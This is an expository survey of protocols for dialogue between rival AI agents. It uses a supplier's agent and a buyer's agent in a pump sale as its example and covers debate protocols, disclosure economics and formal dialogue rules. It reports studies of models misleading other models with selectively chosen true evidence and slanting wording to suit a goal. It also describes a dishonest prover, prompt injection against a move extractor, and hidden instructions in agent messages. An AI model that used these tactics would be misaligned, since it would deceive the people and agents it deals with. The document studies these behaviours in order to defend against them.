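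The protocol has a version for human judges, whose answers can vary from one occasion to the next. The supplier's agent might say that three in four technicians would call a seal sound. If the buyer's agent objects, the judge asks a number of technicians and rules against the supplier's agent if their answers are too far from that figure. This version depends on the final result being robust to small changes in individual judgments. If shifting each judgment's probability by at most δ can shift the final result by at most Kδ, the number of judgments needed grows with K². For an argument of 10,000 steps, the method therefore saves work only if K is well below 100.

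The main limitation is the requirement to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a protocol could handle arguments too long to write out and still give the honest debater an efficient strategy. Prover-estimator debate is a partial answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can verify a computation made of s logic gates by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This result has limited relevance to obfuscation because it assumes all-powerful debaters, who can find any flaw.

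### Rejecting fragile arguments at once

The most recent debate protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), rejects an argument if it is too fragile. It replaces the estimates with a simpler choice, in which the first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates the argument's fragility, using the same measure as the corrected stability condition. If the value is above ρ, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

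Suppose the supplier's agent falsely claims that the batch passed 20 of 30 tests and is therefore durable. If the batch is not durable, it passed at most 15 tests, so at least five of the 20 claimed passes are false. Checking one of the 20 at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one. In general, the opponent catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ per split, or 1/ρᵈ after d splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that is 1/64, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of at least one success. If claims split into 30 each time, checking all the smallest claims after three splits would mean checking 27,000.

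This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in ways that matter for rival agents. Its guarantee holds for each question. Following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does, whereas the older guarantee involved an estimator strategy designed for a particular prover. The opponent also doesn't have to know which subclaims are doubtful. If only the supplier's agent knows which test failed, the buyer's agent is no less likely to pick that test.

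The laboratory must still be able to check the chosen result, because a forged report that fools the judge also defeats the protocol. When ρ = 4, the protocol rejects an argument made of 100 parts, even if every part is sound. It also rejects a claim that rests on a majority of 50 out of 99.

Better rules alone can't remove this restriction. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol must ask the judge on the order of ρᵈ questions to check an argument with fragility ρ at each of d levels. They assume that the smallest claims are distinct and that the judge is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask it questions but can't analyse how it reaches its answers. For the 100 parts, this means about 100 examinations. A designer could avoid the bound by replacing the judge with something the debaters can analyse, such as a program that checks proofs, but they can't analyse a person's judgment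 about a worn seal in this way.

A buyer with no equally capable agent may be able to do without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two agents of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single prover answers to a verifier, who spot-checks the judgments used in a computation. One group of protocols works if the result would stay the same even with a small share ε of those judgments wrong. A false result then requires more than that share to be wrong, and the number of checks needed grows roughly with 1/ε. If ε is 5%, 60 random checks would have less than a 5% chance of missing every error behind a false result. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method can efficiently check every computation whose result depends on all the judgments being right.

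Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same conclusion from their experiments in 2020. They thought one could trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument was small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Experiments so far

The guarantees for these protocols are theorems about idealised debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had a computer check a slightly modified version of their 2023 result for variable judges. The published proof in the first version of prover-estimator debate contained an error. The July 2026 paper leaves training language models with prover-estimator debate to future work, and recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The October paper reports no experiments either.

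*Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a simpler exchange, in which one model splits its answer into subclaims and another challenges them. Answers whose subclaims survived without revision were right 29 to 35 percentage points more often than the rest. This gap depended on the challenger's knowledge. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the challenger, it was large in chemistry but only 9.9 points in physics, where spotting an error took more understanding of the subject.

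*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests a dishonest prover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to difficult science questions and tried to convince the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 of wrong ones in at most 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs when Sonnet picked a plausible one and defended it, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet argued more strategically, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models followed instructions in a prompt, and neither had been trained to win such exchanges, so a trained manipulator might do better. The test also doesn't isolate obfuscation, because that would require a false argument whose flaw neither model could find.

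*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains small models in a related setting, mathematical word problems, where a verifier learns to score solutions written by other models. The problems are short enough for the verifier to read each solution in full, so they don't test whether anyone can find a flaw in an argument too large to read.

The 2020 work with people therefore remains the only direct demonstration of obfuscated arguments in debate. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so its absence from their results is not evidence that it has gone away. He wanted new datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes called for well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each case, and for a test of whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.

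## Misleading with true statements

Even if the rules limited the supplier's agent to statements that are true, supported, relevant and short enough to check, the agent could still choose which tests to run, which results to leave out, and how to order and word what it reports.

### How silence can reveal a bad report

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who may conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proves that the salesman gains nothing by concealing data if the buyer is suspicious enough, and credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

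Suppose a single report states how many years the batch will last. One, two, three, four and five years are equally likely, and the buyer pays in proportion to the number of years it expects. The supplier's agent can show the report or say nothing, and the buyer's agent knows that the report exists. If the buyer's agent learned nothing from silence, it would expect the average, three years. But it can reason as follows:

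1. A supplier with a report of four or five years would show it, because that beats three. Silence therefore means one, two or three years, which average two.
2. A supplier with three years would then show its report too. Silence means one or two years, an average of 1.5.
3. A supplier with two years would also show its report. Silence means one year.

Only the supplier with the worst report has nothing to gain by showing it, so the buyer can infer from a supplier's silence that its report is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

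Milgrom's own proof covers any number of pieces of data. A supplier can always disclose everything, so it never has to settle for a lower estimate than its data justify. If the buyer understands how suppliers behave, its estimates are also right on average. An estimate that was too high for one supplier would then have to be offset by one that was too low for another, so no supplier can get a higher estimate than its data justify.

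The buyer must be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the original pump case, the buyer's agent sees two passes and does not know there was a third test, so it cannot infer anything from the missing result.

The buyer also needs time to examine all the data. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only some of it, the seller can present the most favourable items. Suppose three tests measured lifetimes of six, five and two years, and the buyer's agent has time for two results. The supplier's agent shows the six and the five, so the buyer's agent can infer only that the third result was five or less. A limit on length therefore protects against overload but gives the supplier's agent more room to select favourable results.

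Language models may not be suspicious enough for unravelling to work. In the bargaining experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents with private information rarely lied outright, but they consistently misled the other side or withheld facts that would have helped it. The uninformed agents generally scored at or above the midpoint on a scale of credulity. A dialogue rule could compensate by treating an unanswered request for a report as if the report showed the worst possible result, but this would be unfair to a supplier that has no report.

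### When silence has an innocent explanation

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business itself. One explanation he gives is that nobody can verify that a manager has no news, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

Suppose half of all suppliers have no report, and their batches last three years on average, like everyone else's. Out of 100 suppliers, 50 have no report and ten have a report for each lifetime from one to five years. If those with one or two years stay silent, the average lifetime among silent suppliers is

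(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 180/70 ≈ 2.57 years.

Silence is worth 2.57 years, so a supplier with a two-year report prefers to stay silent, while one with a three-year report prefers to show it. This pattern is therefore stable, and it is the only one that is. If only the one-year suppliers stayed silent, for example, silence would be worth 160/60 ≈ 2.67 years, and the two-year suppliers would join them.

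The buyer is right on average, but it pays a one-year supplier as if the pumps would last 2.57 years. Honest suppliers with no report also lose, since they get paid for 2.57 years instead of three. The supplier's agent described earlier, which won by hiding a calibration certificate, benefited from the same uncertainty.

Suppliers can hide more when the innocent explanation for silence is more common. If only one supplier in ten lacks a report, silence is worth about 1.71 years and only the one-year suppliers stay quiet. In these examples, the two-year suppliers also stay quiet once more than a sixth of suppliers lack a report. Dye reaches a similar conclusion about company shares in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*: a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to learn whether it has received information.

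Disclosure may also have a cost, such as the laboratory's fee for certifying a report. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats having no report as an infinite cost of disclosure, so one model covers both obstacles. It shows that full disclosure can remain stable when costs are positive, but that there is often a second stable pattern in which some suppliers withhold.

The pumps illustrate this if every supplier has a report and certifying it costs the equivalent of 0.6 years of durability. If the buyer takes silence to mean one year, a two-year supplier discloses, because it keeps the equivalent of 1.4 years after paying for certification. If the buyer takes silence to mean 1.5 years, the same supplier does better by staying silent, and the buyer's estimate turns out to be right. A rule announcing in advance how the buyer will interpret silence could therefore affect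 how much suppliers disclose.

### Choosing what to test

A supplier that must publish every result can still decide which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice. In its example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report the result honestly to a judge, who knows how the investigation works.

Suppose a batch of pumps is good with probability 0.3 and neither side knows whether it is. The buyer's agent accepts the batch if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The supplier's agent always wants the batch accepted. It chooses a test, explains openly how the test works and reports the result, whatever it is.

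| Test | Share of batches accepted | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 70% |
| A test that identifies every good and bad batch | 30% | 100% |
| The supplier's best test | 60% | 70% |

The supplier's best test passes every good batch and 3/7 of the bad ones, which the supplier might achieve by running the pumps at a light enough load. Out of 100 batches, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 70 × 3/7 = 30 bad ones. A batch that passes is therefore good with probability 30/60 = 0.5, just enough for the buyer's agent to accept it. The other 40 batches fail and are certainly bad.

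No other test would get more batches accepted, because the buyer's estimate, averaged over all possible results, must equal the original 0.3. The estimate can therefore reach 0.5 or more at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time.

The buyer gains nothing from the test. Without it, the buyer's agent rejects all 100 batches, which is the correct decision for the 70 bad ones. With it, the agent accepts the 30 good batches but also accepts 30 bad ones, so it still makes 70 correct decisions.

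### Is an openly designed test manipulation?

The case against calling it manipulation is that the buyer's agent never believes anything false. After a pass, it correctly puts the chance of a good batch at 0.5. The supplier's agent hides nothing, so it is not covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense. It also doesn't tell a half-truth, because that requires the speaker to want the hearer to draw a false conclusion.

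However, the supplier chose the test for its effect on the buyer's decision and passed over a more informative one. On Klenk's account, someone can manipulate by disregarding whether a method reveals reasons to the other party, so deliberately choosing an uninformative test might qualify. The buyer also ends up with 30 bad batches that a better test would have exposed.

If the buyer was not entitled to a better test, the supplier's agent seems to be driving a hard bargain, like a seller that does not reveal its lowest price. If the supplier had promised a thorough test, testing under a light load would break that promise.

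The verdict also depends on what the buyer knows about the design. Little (2023), who surveys formal models of persuasion, considers only targets that are fully rational and understand the speaker's strategy. Suppose instead that the buyer's agent wrongly assumes bad batches always fail. It then treats a pass as proof of quality, when the probability that a passing batch is good is only 0.5. If the supplier's agent exploits this mistake, it is manipulating the buyer, even though "the batch passed" is true. A protocol could guard against this by requiring anyone who cites a test to state how often bad batches pass it.

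### What language models do with true evidence

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) measured how language models select and present evidence. It had various models try to persuade a small one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared their behaviour with the predictions of Bayesian persuasion theory. Larger models disclosed information in ways closer to those predictions, which suggests that models may become more skilful at selecting evidence as they improve.

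Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether true fragments alone could make models accept a rumour. They drew on Twitter posts about six real events and gave GPT-4.1-mini three roles:

- A writer selected facts and composed a story that made the rumour plausible.
- An editor cut the story into short posts and ordered them, often placing clarifying details after suggestive ones.
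- A director rejected anything the sources did not support, and sent weak drafts back for revision.

No post could present the rumour as an established fact. Another model then read the posts and wrote down its conclusions before seeing the rumour. After seeing it, the model judged whether the posts supported it.

Hu and colleagues ran this test on 1,090 rumours and 14 models, five times for each combination. Twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. In one case, the posts reported that a police officer was at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

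Acceptance depended heavily on how the attacker assembled the material. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a single prompt that did all the work at once. Asking the reader to reason step by step raised acceptance in both of the small models that Hu and colleagues tested this way, perhaps because the models used the extra reasoning to elaborate a story they already found plausible.

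Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so a model that accepted a rumour went beyond the evidence but was not necessarily wrong. The 14 models were also small or fairly old, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

A seller's agent may slant its evidence without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three favourable and three adverse facts about a product, policy or other choice, and asked for a short summary to support a decision. The models worked either in a neutral role or for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan. The experiment covered 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations.

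The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. They mentioned 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral condition and 98.5% with the goal. But with the goal, in pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. One model described an annual maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and a plan's lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net".

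JANUS scores the text and does not measure whether readers change their minds. In a small check, two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which had come from a model with a goal. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time among the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and 14% of the time among the 25 with the lowest. The effect varied by subject and was close to zero for most models in legal scenarios.

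A duty to mention every material fact would have changed little in these summaries, since the models already mentioned almost all of them.

### Duties to disclose

A duty to disclose is easiest to enforce when an outsider can check which reports exist. If the laboratory kept a register of every test it began, a supplier with a one-year report could no longer pass as a supplier without one. Unravelling would work again, and a supplier that had no report would get paid for three years instead of 2.57.

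But the register would also remove a reason to test. In the market where half of suppliers have no report, a supplier that obtains one gets paid for 3.43 years on average, because it can show a good result and hide a bad one. Without a report, it gets paid for 2.57 years. With the register, both figures would be three years, so no supplier would have a reason to pay for a test. A designer may therefore have to require testing as well as disclosure, and decide who pays.

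Forcing a seller to reveal its motives can backfire too. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller that discloses information about an object's value partly to steer buyers towards more profitable sales. If buyers can see how profitable each sale is, steering no longer works, and the seller may disclose less about the object.

More information doesn't always help language models reach better deals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared agents under different levels of disclosure. In trading, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains but increased GPT-6 Luna's. In bargaining, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 proposed more balanced offers under full disclosure but reached much less balanced outcomes.

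A protocol could limit slanted presentation by requiring test results in a fixed form and order. This would make it harder to put the favourable results first, but a rigid form may leave no room for a legitimate explanation, such as a faulty rig. A prompt can also help. When Giannouris and colleagues told two models not to soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording fell by more than 60% in both. But the supplier writes its own agent's prompt, so the buyer cannot count on it to include such an instruction.

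### Checking for direct support

The buyer has more control over how its own agent reads. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns a model when a set of posts strongly promotes a claim but no single post directly supports it. The model could then answer "uncertain". In a test with 158 rumours and 80 non-rumours, this raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

Part of this improvement may come from greater caution. An agent that rejected every claim in the test would be right on 158 of 238, or 66.4%, and the best result with the monitor was 76.8%.

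The monitor also has trouble with claims that rest on several pieces of evidence together. It found direct support in only 38.8% of the sets of posts about non-rumour claims. A buyer's agent that required direct support might reject a sound argument that combines the results of several tests. That requirement resembles a strict burden of producing evidence, except that a single item has to meet it.

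### Tests that the listener chooses

In the Kamenica and Gentzkow example, if the buyer's agent picked the test, it could choose one that identifies every bad batch, and all its decisions would be correct. But it would need to know which test to ask for, and someone would have to pay for the test.

The listener should not always choose, though. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example with two scores, the buyer made fewer mistakes when the supplier's agent chose which score to reveal. The agent already knew both scores, so its choice carried information. A supplier that designs a test before anyone knows the result has no such information to reveal.

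Another option is to let the supplier design the test but commit the buyer's agent to rejecting any batch with less than a 90% chance of being good. The supplier's best test then passes one bad batch in 21. The buyer accepts about 33% of batches and makes the right decision about 97% of the time. The buyer must keep to the rule even when a batch has an 80% chance of being good and accepting it would be sensible. If no available test is accurate enough, the buyer will reject good batches.

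### An opposing party

A rival supplier's agent would have good reason to point out the failed test or the light load. But it can do so only if it can see the evidence, and the supplier may reasonably object to showing its files to a competitor.

Extra agents that see only the selected evidence help much less. When Hu and colleagues had five agents read the same posts and vote, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

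An opponent selects evidence too. According to *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019), the effects of selective disclosure depend on how much senders compete and how wary receivers are, and receivers can sometimes benefit from it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when an opponent helps the judge reach the correct verdict, a debater can choose among winning arguments to influence what else the judge learns.

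## Language models under formal dialogue rules

The rules described so far apply to moves such as "why φ" and "φ since S". Language models write ordinary sentences, so a program must identify the moves in those sentences before it can apply the rules. Snaith and Wells (2024), in *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, proposed that a dialogue game regulate the conversation while the model supplies the language. In two later experiments, models debated under such rules.

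### From free text to a winner

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate using Prakken's six moves. The first speaker opens with a one-sentence claim, the second argues against it, and they continue in turns of up to five sentences. After each turn, the platform processes the text as follows:

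1. A language model labels each sentence with exactly one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context.
2. The platform updates the speaker's commitment store by Prakken's rules.
3. Before a claim or premise goes in, a language model judges whether the store already contains something similar. If it does, the platform discards the new statement.
4. Further prompts ask whether the speaker has conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own. If so, the debate ends and the opponent wins.

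A debate with no winner after 40 turns is a draw. Debates involving a person also end in a draw after 30 minutes.

Debates in PERSUASIO are what Prakken calls pure persuasion, in which a speaker loses only by giving up. The system does not compute a grounded extension or track which side is ahead. Robinson and colleagues call success in these debates "logical persuasiveness", but a speaker with bad arguments can avoid defeat by never conceding.

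### Impressions and formal outcomes

Thirteen computer science students and nine model set-ups took part. The set-ups were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions. The first version was the plain model, and the second was a pipeline in which separate agents drafted each permitted type of reply and another agent chose the most persuasive sentences. The third added a database of political arguments to the pipeline.

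The debaters held 192 debates about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models faced each other in 144, people faced models in 36, and people faced each other in 12. Robinson and colleagues then asked 3,234 people to compare excerpts from different debates and choose the more persuasive speaker, which gave 9,702 judgements.

They ranked the 22 debaters with a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each debater i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the probability of i beating j, e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), fits the results as well as possible. They fitted it once to the readers' judgements and once to the debate outcomes. Some debaters did very differently in the two rankings:

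| Debater | Rank by impression | Rank by formal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pipeline with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, pipeline with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

All nine model set-ups ranked above every human by impression, but a human ranked first by formal outcome. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

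Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sound more persuasive than their formal results justify. The results from the set-ups with the database fit that conclusion, but the models as a group still did better than the humans on formal outcomes, with an average rank of 8.0 against 13.9. The gap was wider when they were ranked by impression, with averages of 5 and 16.

The formal ranking is also the weaker of the two. Each model judged whether it had itself conceded or retracted, so the ranking partly measures stubbornness. The pipeline's prompt for choosing sentences also ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing these results with a neutral adjudicator's. A supplier's agent whose developers reward it for sales would have an even stronger reason never to concede.

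The humans' positions rest on fewer than five debates each on average. Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its high formal rank comes entirely from debates with other models. The readers saw only four turns at a time, while the formal outcome depended on the whole debate. This difference could explain part of the disagreement between the rankings. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and used a single topic. The models are also well behind those available in late 2026.

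PERSUASIO shows that models can debate under a version of Prakken's system, but it does not measure whether the system made them more honest. Its main limitations as evidence about manipulation are that it has no comparison group debating without the rules and that no debater was told to deceive.

### Rules in the prompt

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that does include a small comparison group. The experiment used DE, the revision of Mackenzie's system that followed the trials with the programs Simon and Chris. In those trials, a referee program blocked illegal moves. In this experiment, the rules were only part of GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, so nothing stopped the model from breaking them.

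The original rules made too little provision for conceding, and the model sometimes questioned every statement the user made. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited the number of questions and told the model to concede when it ran out of arguments or could not refute the user. The model had nothing to gain from delaying the debate, so endless challenges can arise even when no one intends to obstruct.

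People debated the model given formal dialogue rules 28 times and ordinary ChatGPT ten times. Another 13 debates were between models. Participants rated the model with rules 3.8 out of 5 for persuasive skill, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT. De Wynter and Yuan report that 11% changed their minds after debating the model with rules, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. But 3% of ten people is less than one person, and ten debates are too few to make that comparison very reliable.

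The prompt told the model to be honest and factual and not to make the argument personal. Some participants nevertheless felt manipulated. Three said the model was lying, and one thought its long replies were meant to disorient them. Another said "it tried to bully me". These comments suggest that a model can follow rules about moves and still pressure people in many ways, though they don't establish that this model was trying to manipulate anyone.

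De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models could recognise the parts of an argument. Five professional annotators and four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, read the transcripts and answered questions such as whether a speaker had given reasons for a claim. The annotators agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement. The models' agreement with the annotators averaged at most about 0.3, although GPT-4o reached about 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. The models often found no reasons where the annotators found some. A buyer's agent with this weakness might keep challenging a claim that the supplier's agent had already supported.

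### How a label changes the debate

PERSUASIO depends on a model recognising moves correctly. Robinson and colleagues tested its classifier on 60 sentences, ten of each of six types. The models labelled about two-thirds of the sentences correctly and scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1. This measure combines how often a label is right with how many sentences of that type the classifier finds, averaged over the types.

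If each label has a 66% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every label in a five-sentence turn is right is only 0.66⁵ ≈ 13%. Real debates may be easier to label, since they probably contain more plain claims than the balanced test did, and newer models may classify better.

Much of the difficulty came from telling "why" from "question". When Robinson and colleagues left "why" out of the test, the score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. The instructions are themselves ambiguous. One rule labels any request for justification as "why", while another labels every interrogative without the word "why" as "question". The table applies the instructions to sentences from the pump dispute:

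| Sentence | Likely label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "What evidence is there that the batch is durable?" | "Why" or "question" | If the label is "question", the supplier's agent may simply repeat its claim, without giving a reason |
| "I accept that one test was a failure, but the rig was faulty." | "Concede" or "claim", but not both | Either the admission or the excuse goes unrecognised |
| "You have until noon to decide." | "Claim" | A deadline goes on the record as if it were a point in the debate |

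The first of these errors would remove the burden of proof. A manipulator could also look for wordings that the classifier tends to mislabel, such as a retraction phrased as a clarification.

The deadline is a problem because Prakken's moves do not include orders, threats or promises, and PERSUASIO has no label for "none of these". *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models playing the social deduction game *Among Us*, uses broader categories, including directives, which are meant to get the hearer to act, and commissives, which commit the speaker to a future action. Adding such labels would make pressure easier to spot but would give the classifier more types to confuse.

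### When two statements count as the same

A commitment store also needs a way to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether a new statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments. Robinson and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this check.

Suppose the supplier's agent says that the pumps last five years with an annual overhaul, and later says that they last five years without one. If the model judges these statements similar, the platform leaves the second out of the store, although it remains in the transcript. A program that checks the store during a warranty dispute will then find only the weaker promise. If the model is too strict about what counts as similar, the store fills with paraphrases, and retracting one may leave the others in place.

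The platform's prompts look for duplicates, concessions and retractions, but not for contradictions, which dialogue rules are otherwise good at catching. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose such a check. They would translate a dialogue into a set of logical rules, Σ_D, and combine it with the protocol, Σ_P, and the properties that the designer wants the dialogue to have, Σ_V. The dialogue passes if the combination does not imply a contradiction:

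Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

Unlike Mackenzie's system, this check could catch the contradiction in the earlier example about rubber seals, because a theorem prover can follow several steps of inference. But a contradiction does not always mean that the agent did something wrong, because the designer may have required too much in Σ_V. The method also relies on a function that turns utterances into logic, and Nieves and colleagues list doing this reliably for real conversations as an open problem.

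The same difficulty affects argumentation frameworks, since someone has to decide which arguments attack which. In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), a model decides which proposals from three perspectives on an agent's memories attack which others, and a program then computes the grounded extension. Across four queries, the model produced zero, two, three and six attacks. The program accepts all three proposals when there are no attacks and none when there are six, because each proposal then attacks both of the others. The designers want the attacks to depend on the query, but the example shows how strongly the result of the exact calculation depends on the model's judgement.

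*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared language models' rankings of the arguments in debates with those of a formal method. The models read the debates as plain text, while the formal method used the attack and support relations between arguments. The rankings agreed moderately, and less well when the input was long or the discourse was disrupted. A speaker could therefore try to confuse a model by making the debate longer or jumping between topics.

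### The listener reads the whole message

In PERSUASIO, a model receives its opponent's actual words along with the dialogue history, so even a perfect classifier would not limit what the model reads. The platform uses the label "claim" to determine how to treat a sentence, but any compliment or threat in the sentence still reaches the opponent.

Ordinary software for agents also restricts a message's label but not its content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample message format with eight permitted labels, including "inform", "propose", "accept" and "query", and a content field that can hold any text. A function inserts both the label and the content into the receiving model's prompt. A program can reject a message with an unknown label, but it would deliver an "inform" message containing flattery, a false deadline or a hidden instruction.

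A designer could pass on only the extracted moves. The buyer's agent would then see "claim: the batch passed two tests", without the remark about how experienced a buyer it is. This would remove some forms of pressure, though a true but misleading selection of facts would still get through. The model that extracts the moves would also have to read the original message, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to make it record, for example, a concession that the buyer's agent never made. The designer could limit the damage by letting the extractor update only the store of the party that sent the message.

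### Records that control actions

A buyer can restrict what its own agent does with information from the supplier's agent, instead of policing what the supplier's agent says. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording an agent's reasoning. Each record includes what the agent claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim needed, what evidence the agent offered, what it tested, what is missing, and what verdict followed. The main rule is that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as saving a memory, approving a plan or updating an obligation, until the record contains a verdict.

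They illustrate this with a flood rescue. A model predicts that a plan will succeed, but its scores show that the situation is unlike its training data. The system holds the plan back and requests a drone observation. It then adds a revision to the record, without erasing the earlier entry, and approves a different route.

In the pump case, the buyer's agent would have to write a record before ordering. If the record showed that the laboratory's full list of tests was missing, the order would wait, even if the supplier's agent had been convincing. The buyer could adopt this rule without the supplier's consent, which is an advantage over a shared protocol. But the buyer's agent would still have to realise that there might be other tests. An agent that had already accepted the two passes as sufficient might record nothing as missing and approve the order.

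Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate an accident afterwards. They don't claim that it makes the model's reasoning more correct. The flood rescue is only an illustration, and they leave the evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how often such records would stop a bad decision.

Records of promises need different rules from records of claims. In Prakken's system, a speaker can retract its own claim, but if the supplier's agent has promised to replace any pump that breaks, it should not be able to cancel that promise in the same way. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) notes that in research on social commitments, the power to release an agent from a promise belongs to the party owed the promise, or to whatever authority governs the exchange. The record would then have to show who withdrew a commitment and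 whether they had the right to. It would still not show that the agent could keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) addresses this problem, since agents sometimes promise actions that their software cannot perform.

### Restricting agents to structured messages

The mapping problem disappears if agents don't use free text. Two older agent languages, FIPA ACL (which has 22 message types) and KQML, label each message with a type, but according to *CoordX Types* (2026), neither restricts the language of the content. FIPA's own content language describes mental attitudes, which another agent cannot check. *CoordX Types* draws on a school of computer security that recommends making an input language no more powerful than the task requires.

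A label also doesn't ensure that two agents mean the same thing by a word. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticizes both FIPA ACL and newer protocols such as A2A on this point. FIPA messages can name a shared vocabulary, but FIPA provides no way to reconcile two different ones. For example, a supplier's agent might use "durable" for pumps that last five years with new seals every year, while a buyer's agent takes the word to mean that the pumps need no maintenance. The supplier's message can then mislead the buyer's agent even if its label and format are correct.

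Some systems also formalize the content. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which an AI explains its decisions to a person. It has four moves, "query", "support", "refute" and "understand", whose content is written in propositional logic. The system defines an argument much as Parsons and colleagues do, and two arguments conflict exactly when their combined premises imply a contradiction.

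A program can find the conflicts without using a language model to judge them. The checks always finish, although large ones may take a long time. Checks in the more expressive logic that Denzinger's agents use are not guaranteed to finish.

The drawback is that somebody has to state every relevant premise. In the pump dispute, "the third test was a failure" and "the rig was out of calibration" do not contradict each other. A program recognises the objection only if one side states that the third result counts and the other states that results from an uncalibrated rig do not. A person or a language model would usually recognise the objection without those statements.

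Speakers could also choose their own labels. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) provide separate moves for three requests that all resemble "why". A speaker can ask for a justification of a disputed statement, an explanation of an accepted one, or the meaning of a term. This avoids the confusion that affected PERSUASIO's classifier. Medical experts tried a prototype in a user study. The game is designed for players who cooperate, however, and a seller could label its messages falsely, so the other agent would need a way to dispute the labels.

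Restricting the language also removes things an honest agent may need to say. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that natural language conveys nuance, context and social cues that formal agent languages cannot encode. Losing the social cues may help, because a form without a field for compliments leaves less room for flattery. But the supplier's agent may also be unable to explain that a failure probably came from a seal it has since replaced, or to warn about a fault another customer found.

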